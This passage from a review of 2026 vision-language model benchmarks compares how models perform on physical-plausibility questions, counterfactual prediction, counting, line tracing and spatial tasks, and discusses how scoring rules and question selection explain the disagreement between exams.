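Information about plausibility therefore weakened as it passed through most models, but some of it reached the last layer. The models mostly failed to use this remaining information in their answers, as happened with the red and blue dots. The written rules might have helped a model use it, because they stated, for example, that a ball stopping in mid-air is implausible. The rules improved the probes' results for all three LLaVA-OneVision models and the largest InternVL, but worsened them for all three Qwens.

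It is less clear that the probes found a general sense of what is possible. GRASP has only 16 scenes, and the researchers divided the clips rather than the scenes into training and test sets. A probe could learn what the impossible ending looks like in each scene without learning anything that applies to a new one. The encoder's vectors clustered by scene, which would make this easier.

The probes performed at chance on IntPhys 2, the harder set. The features may still have contained the relevant information, because the researchers averaged them over time and space for each clip, which could hide a brief event such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The probes scored perfectly only on GRASP's simple questions about shape and movement.

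### Answering without the video

Anyone who reads that somebody dropped an apple can predict that it will fall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much models rely on such knowledge by testing them with a real video, with no video, and with a video whose accompanying text contained a false statement. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | With the video | Without the video | Misleading text |
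| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.4 | 93.9 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 90.0 | 48.6 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 90.1 | 85.2 | 44.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 84.7 | 78.6 | 44.7 |

Removing the video lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points, so an accuracy of 98% on these questions is almost no evidence that a model understands what it sees. Google's Gemini wrote the questions and physics experts revised them, but models could evidently still infer most of the answers from the wording.

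Zhu and colleagues interpret GPT-5.4's strong result with misleading text as evidence of visual understanding. They may be right about some questions, such as one that reverses the direction of a moving train. But GPT-5.4 might also detect physically wrong outcomes from the text alone. Testing it on the misleading questions without the videos would settle this.

Questions were much harder to guess when the possible answers were pictures. GPT-5.4 scored 37.5% when choosing the next frame from six candidates, where chance is 16.7%. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%, so some models can do much more than repeat familiar associations. When models made mistakes, they often chose a frame from too late in the sequence. For a hairdryer pointed at a piece of paper, one model predicted roughly the right effect but chose a frame in which the paper had already blown far away, instead of the one in which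 it began to flutter.

### Changing one condition

*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested perception, prediction and judgements of plausibility separately, using real and AI-generated videos. People removed any question about causes or predictions that could be answered without watching the video.

One task is counterfactual. A video might show something sliding on ice, and the model has to choose what would happen if the same event took place on a cobbled road. All the options fit the objects in the video, so recognising the objects isn't enough to find the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for this and five other tasks.

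| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial relations and other visible facts | 79.5 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 75.0 |
| Putting frames in order | 90.7 | 82.7 | 90.0 | 57.3 |
| Explaining what caused an event | 77.1 | 77.6 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Predicting what happens next | 58.5 | 46.7 | 34.8 | 28.9 |
| Predicting under a changed condition | 49.6 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 26.9 |
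| Choosing the more plausible video | 57.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 |

Kimi K2.5 is the clearest evidence that good perception doesn't guarantee good prediction. It was slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 at visible facts and almost as good at ordering frames, but 24 points worse at predicting what would happen next. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best counterfactual score of the 16 models but was still wrong about half the time.

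In the last row, models could also answer that the two videos are equally plausible. That is the correct answer when both are real, but models often picked one anyway. They had less trouble distinguishing real videos from generated ones. Some models also gave almost every video the same plausibility rating. Qwen3-VL-8B mostly chose the highest rating, and its ratings barely correlated with the reference ratings (about 0.02, compared with 0.61 for GPT-6 Sol).

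The counterfactual scores don't necessarily mean models misunderstand cause and effect. Some wrong options describe the right kind of event but the wrong amount, such as an object stopping slightly too early. A model could know that cobbles slow things down more than ice and still choose one of these options. The answers are also less certain than DominoBench's. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write the questions and people checked them, but nobody repeated the event on cobbles to see what happened.

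## The strongest models of 2026 on elementary visual tasks

Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 test models on things that most people can see by looking, and the results vary widely. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 84.5% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) but only 10.6% of those in *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026).

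### One right answer or sixteen

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions, 316 of them with a picture. One requires counting the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three variants that need the same skill.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the percentage of these answers that are correct. The strict score is the probability that a model gets all four questions right four times each, if we draw four of its six answers to each question at random. If c_j is the number of correct answers to question j, then

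$$\text{family score}=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

If a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times and the fourth five times, it gets 23 of 24 answers right, an ordinary score of 95.8%. Its family score is 5/15, or 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question avoid the wrong one. A second wrong answer to that question would reduce the family score to 1/15, about 7%, and a third would reduce it to zero.

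The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the ordinary measure but averaged 86% on the strict one. The last two columns of the table give strict scores for the spatial and visual families. All figures are percentages.

| Model | One try | Strict, all families | Strict, spatial | Strict, vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
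| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 74.3 | 62.4 |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail to use it consistently. They base this on the models getting at least one answer right in practically every family of questions. But a model can do that while always failing one of the family's four questions, and most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures are of this kind. When it answers the same question four times, it has a 97.9% chance of getting at least one answer right and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right, so it nearly always gets a question right every time or wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score comes from questions that a model never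 gets right.

Errors seem to depend more on the particular picture or wording than on the skill being tested. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. A model that lacked the skill would have failed the other three variants too.

A single person answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, a lower score than any model in the table achieved on one try. That figure somewhat overstates human accuracy, because questions that fewer than three of four people solved had already been removed. Nobody measured how consistently people answer the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the strict score.

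### Errors that longer reasoning doesn't fix

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The two largest groups are misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors, and a second model found almost the same share, but human annotators didn't validate the labels. The percentages also reflect weak models more than strong ones. Based on the error rates Kelly and colleagues report, the two weakest models produced about a third of all wrong answers and the five best about 9%.

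Extra reasoning helped much more on symbolic tasks than on visual ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic task families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Across the 18 models, higher effort added an average of 1.9 points on counting objects and 2.0 on interpreting arrows and pointers.

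It added 13.1 points on spatial reasoning, which covers questions such as which objects are inside, behind or on top of others. Some of these questions describe the scene in words, which may explain part of the difference.

The exam provides little evidence about physical causality, since only 6 of its 136 families concern physical common sense or cause and effect. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows what such a question might look like. Models see a photograph of horses pulling ploughs and must say whether certain chains are bearing the plough's weight as it drags. The chains are taut, so they are bearing the weight. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that the chains hang slack. Elorian seems to have picked its examples because models fail them, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

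### Following a rope

Zhang and colleagues designed the 17 tasks in their benchmark, ActiveVision, to be impossible to answer from a short description of the picture. In one task, the model has to list, in order, the labelled points along a tangled rope. In another, it has to count the separate areas of grassland in an aerial photograph. A program generates the exact shapes and routes at random, and an image generator then makes the result look like a photograph. A description such as "a tangled rope with letters on it" doesn't give the order of the letters, so the viewer has to keep returning to the image.

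GPT-5.5 was the best of six models, with 9 correct answers out of 85. It got two of the five grassland questions right and none of the five rope questions. Claude Fable 5 got 3 out of 85. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question.

Increasing GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum raised the cost nearly a hundredfold and improved its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. The model also scored 2.4% without any picture. When models had to follow a route, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, and none completed one correctly. If small errors were building up along the way, we would expect the models to go wrong later.

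Letting the models write image-processing code helped a lot. Claude Fable 5 reached 50.6% this way but took about 14 minutes per question. It did best at comparing shapes, which a program can do by measuring them. In several cases the code treated a shadow or a crossing strand as the route, and the model accepted the result even though the mistake was visible in its own marked-up picture.

Nobody appears to have published ActiveVision scores for GPT-6 or any later model, and 10.6% is probably a poor guide to what current models can do. Scores on related tasks have risen sharply:

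- Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, where people score 95.8%. On three-dimensional and multi-view reasoning it scored 89.6%, against 94.1% for people. It was much weaker at exact measurement. When it reconstructed scenes in three dimensions, its error was 2.3 times that of a specialised model.
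- In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw the floor plan of an apartment from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon equalled the human score of 0.586, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.
- GPT-6 Astra can also move a robot's camera to get the view it needs for its next action, as *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports. This is a different ability from inspecting one picture repeatedly.

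### What GPT-6 Astra finds hard

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a current model's strengths and weaknesses. Its 2,876 questions cover 21 abilities. Before accepting a question, the researchers had three people answer it independently, with a limit of one minute, and checked that it couldn't be answered without the picture. They then removed questions that were too easy for models. Each model had three tries at a question and got credit if at least one answer was correct. The table shows results for some of the abilities, in percent.

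| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen 3.8-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | 131 | 10.7 | 27.5 | 22.9 |
| Relative orientation and change of viewpoint | 108 | 23.1 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Mirror images | 64 | 50.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Line tracing | 25 | 28.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Recognising written characters | 484 | 19.6 | 53.9 | 66.9 |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 61.9 | 89.9 | 84.2 |
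| All 21 abilities | 2,876 | 37.2 | 65.6 | 63.9 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 65.1% in the category "space understanding", which consists of orientation and mirror images. That is almost exactly its overall score, so spatial layout isn't a special weakness of this model. The model did much worse on orientation than on mirror images. One question was which way a little fox is looking, when its head faces the viewer but its eyes are turned to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models answered "toward the observer" on every try.

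The improvement in line tracing since GPT-5.6 Sol is the best reason to doubt that the old ActiveVision scores still hold. But that improvement was measured on 25 questions, which may be easier than following a rope through many crossings.

Of these abilities, GPT-6 Astra was weakest at counting, though some of the questions hardly seem elementary. One question is how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. A person counting the rings one at a time would need to count nearly two a second to finish within the one-minute limit.

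### Locating the fault in a three-dimensional task

The earlier study of coloured blocks, in which a probe recovered counts that Qwen3.5-27B failed to report, also examined what makes the task hard. It tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best got 7.2% of the objects entirely right.

The researchers first tested whether the answer format was the problem. Asking about one colour at a time instead of all together barely changed accuracy for the colours present in an object (33.2%, compared with 32.5%). They then laid the same blocks out as separate flat tiles, which raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 3.0% to 52.4%. In many of the remaining mistakes, the model confused gold and yellow. Treating those as one colour raised its score to 89.8% with tiles but only 6.0% with the three-dimensional object.

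So the model can count coloured blocks when each one appears separately, but something about the three-dimensional views prevents it from doing so. The probe's success suggests that the problem lies in how the language model uses the information it receives. The experiment doesn't show which part of the task causes the failure, because the tiles removed several difficulties at once. Blocks no longer hid one another, and there was no second view to combine with the first.

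Longer reasoning didn't help here either. Across several tasks, including colour counting, 42 of 44 written chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained a misreading of the picture, and the models often continued from the misreading without correcting it.

### Why the exams disagree

| | Humanity's First Exam | ActiveVision | HumanSightBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection of questions | At least one earlier model had failed | Generated to require repeated looking | Those that were too easy for models removed |
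| Rule for a correct answer | One try, or all 16 | One try | Any of three tries |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% on one try | 10.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% on one try | – | 65.6% |
| People | 90.8% on the originals | 96.1% | No score reported |

The scoring rule can't explain the widest gaps. GPT-5.5's scores of 84.5% and 10.6% both come from single tries, and GPT-6 Astra did worse on HumanSightBench, with three tries at each question, than on Humanity's First Exam. The choice of questions must matter more, and it can change the result greatly even for a single ability. On counting, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7% in Rasheed and colleagues' tests and 27.5% in HumanSightBench.

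Both Humanity's First Exam and HumanSightBench selected questions partly by how models did on them, and the effect on scores depends on which models those were. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions between May and July 2026 and released the results in November, by which time newer models had overcome most of the older ones' difficulties. Su and colleagues don't say which models they used for screening. If GPT-6 Astra was one of them, its score is lower partly because they removed questions it could answer. Neither exam can therefore show how often a model makes elementary mistakes in everyday use.

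The scoring rule matters more when comparing models within an exam. A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent try would score 60% with one try, 93.6% if one correct answer in three tries were enough, and 21.6% if all three had to be correct. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, requires all three to be correct. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%. Artificial Analysis reports that models that solve similar numbers of tasks can differ greatly in how consistently they solve them.

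People and models also aren't always tested under the same viewing conditions. In HumanSightBench, people could zoom into the original image, while Qwen 3.8-Max and two other models received a resized copy. A person can look again more closely, but a model without tools has to work from whatever its first processing of the image preserved. This is a serious disadvantage with small letters or a rope that crosses itself a dozen times.

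### What this says about captions

None of these scores shows whether captions can teach spatial layout or physical causality. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI attributes the result to years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could include almost any kind of visual training. As with earlier commercial models, outsiders don't know what data the model learned from, so they can't attribute its success on two-dimensional spatial reasoning to captions. They can't attribute its gains over GPT-5.6 Sol to captions either, because OpenAI may have changed the data, encoder and training method together.

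The models' failures can't simply be attributed to gaps in captions either. If they could, models should do worst on whatever people mention least. In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, people who followed COCO's instructions mentioned number much more often than position, yet GPT-6 Astra did far worse on HumanSightBench's counting questions than on its spatial ones. This is only weak evidence against captions as the cause, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty and captions rarely give counts as high as 106.

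Outsiders also can't probe the internal vectors of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't tell whether the encoder lost the direction of the fox's gaze or the language model failed to use it. They could probe Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 38.9% on HumanSightBench's orientation questions. If a probe recovered the direction of gaze from Kimi's encoder, that would rule out a loss there. It wouldn't show what the encoder learned from captions, because it was also trained on other material.
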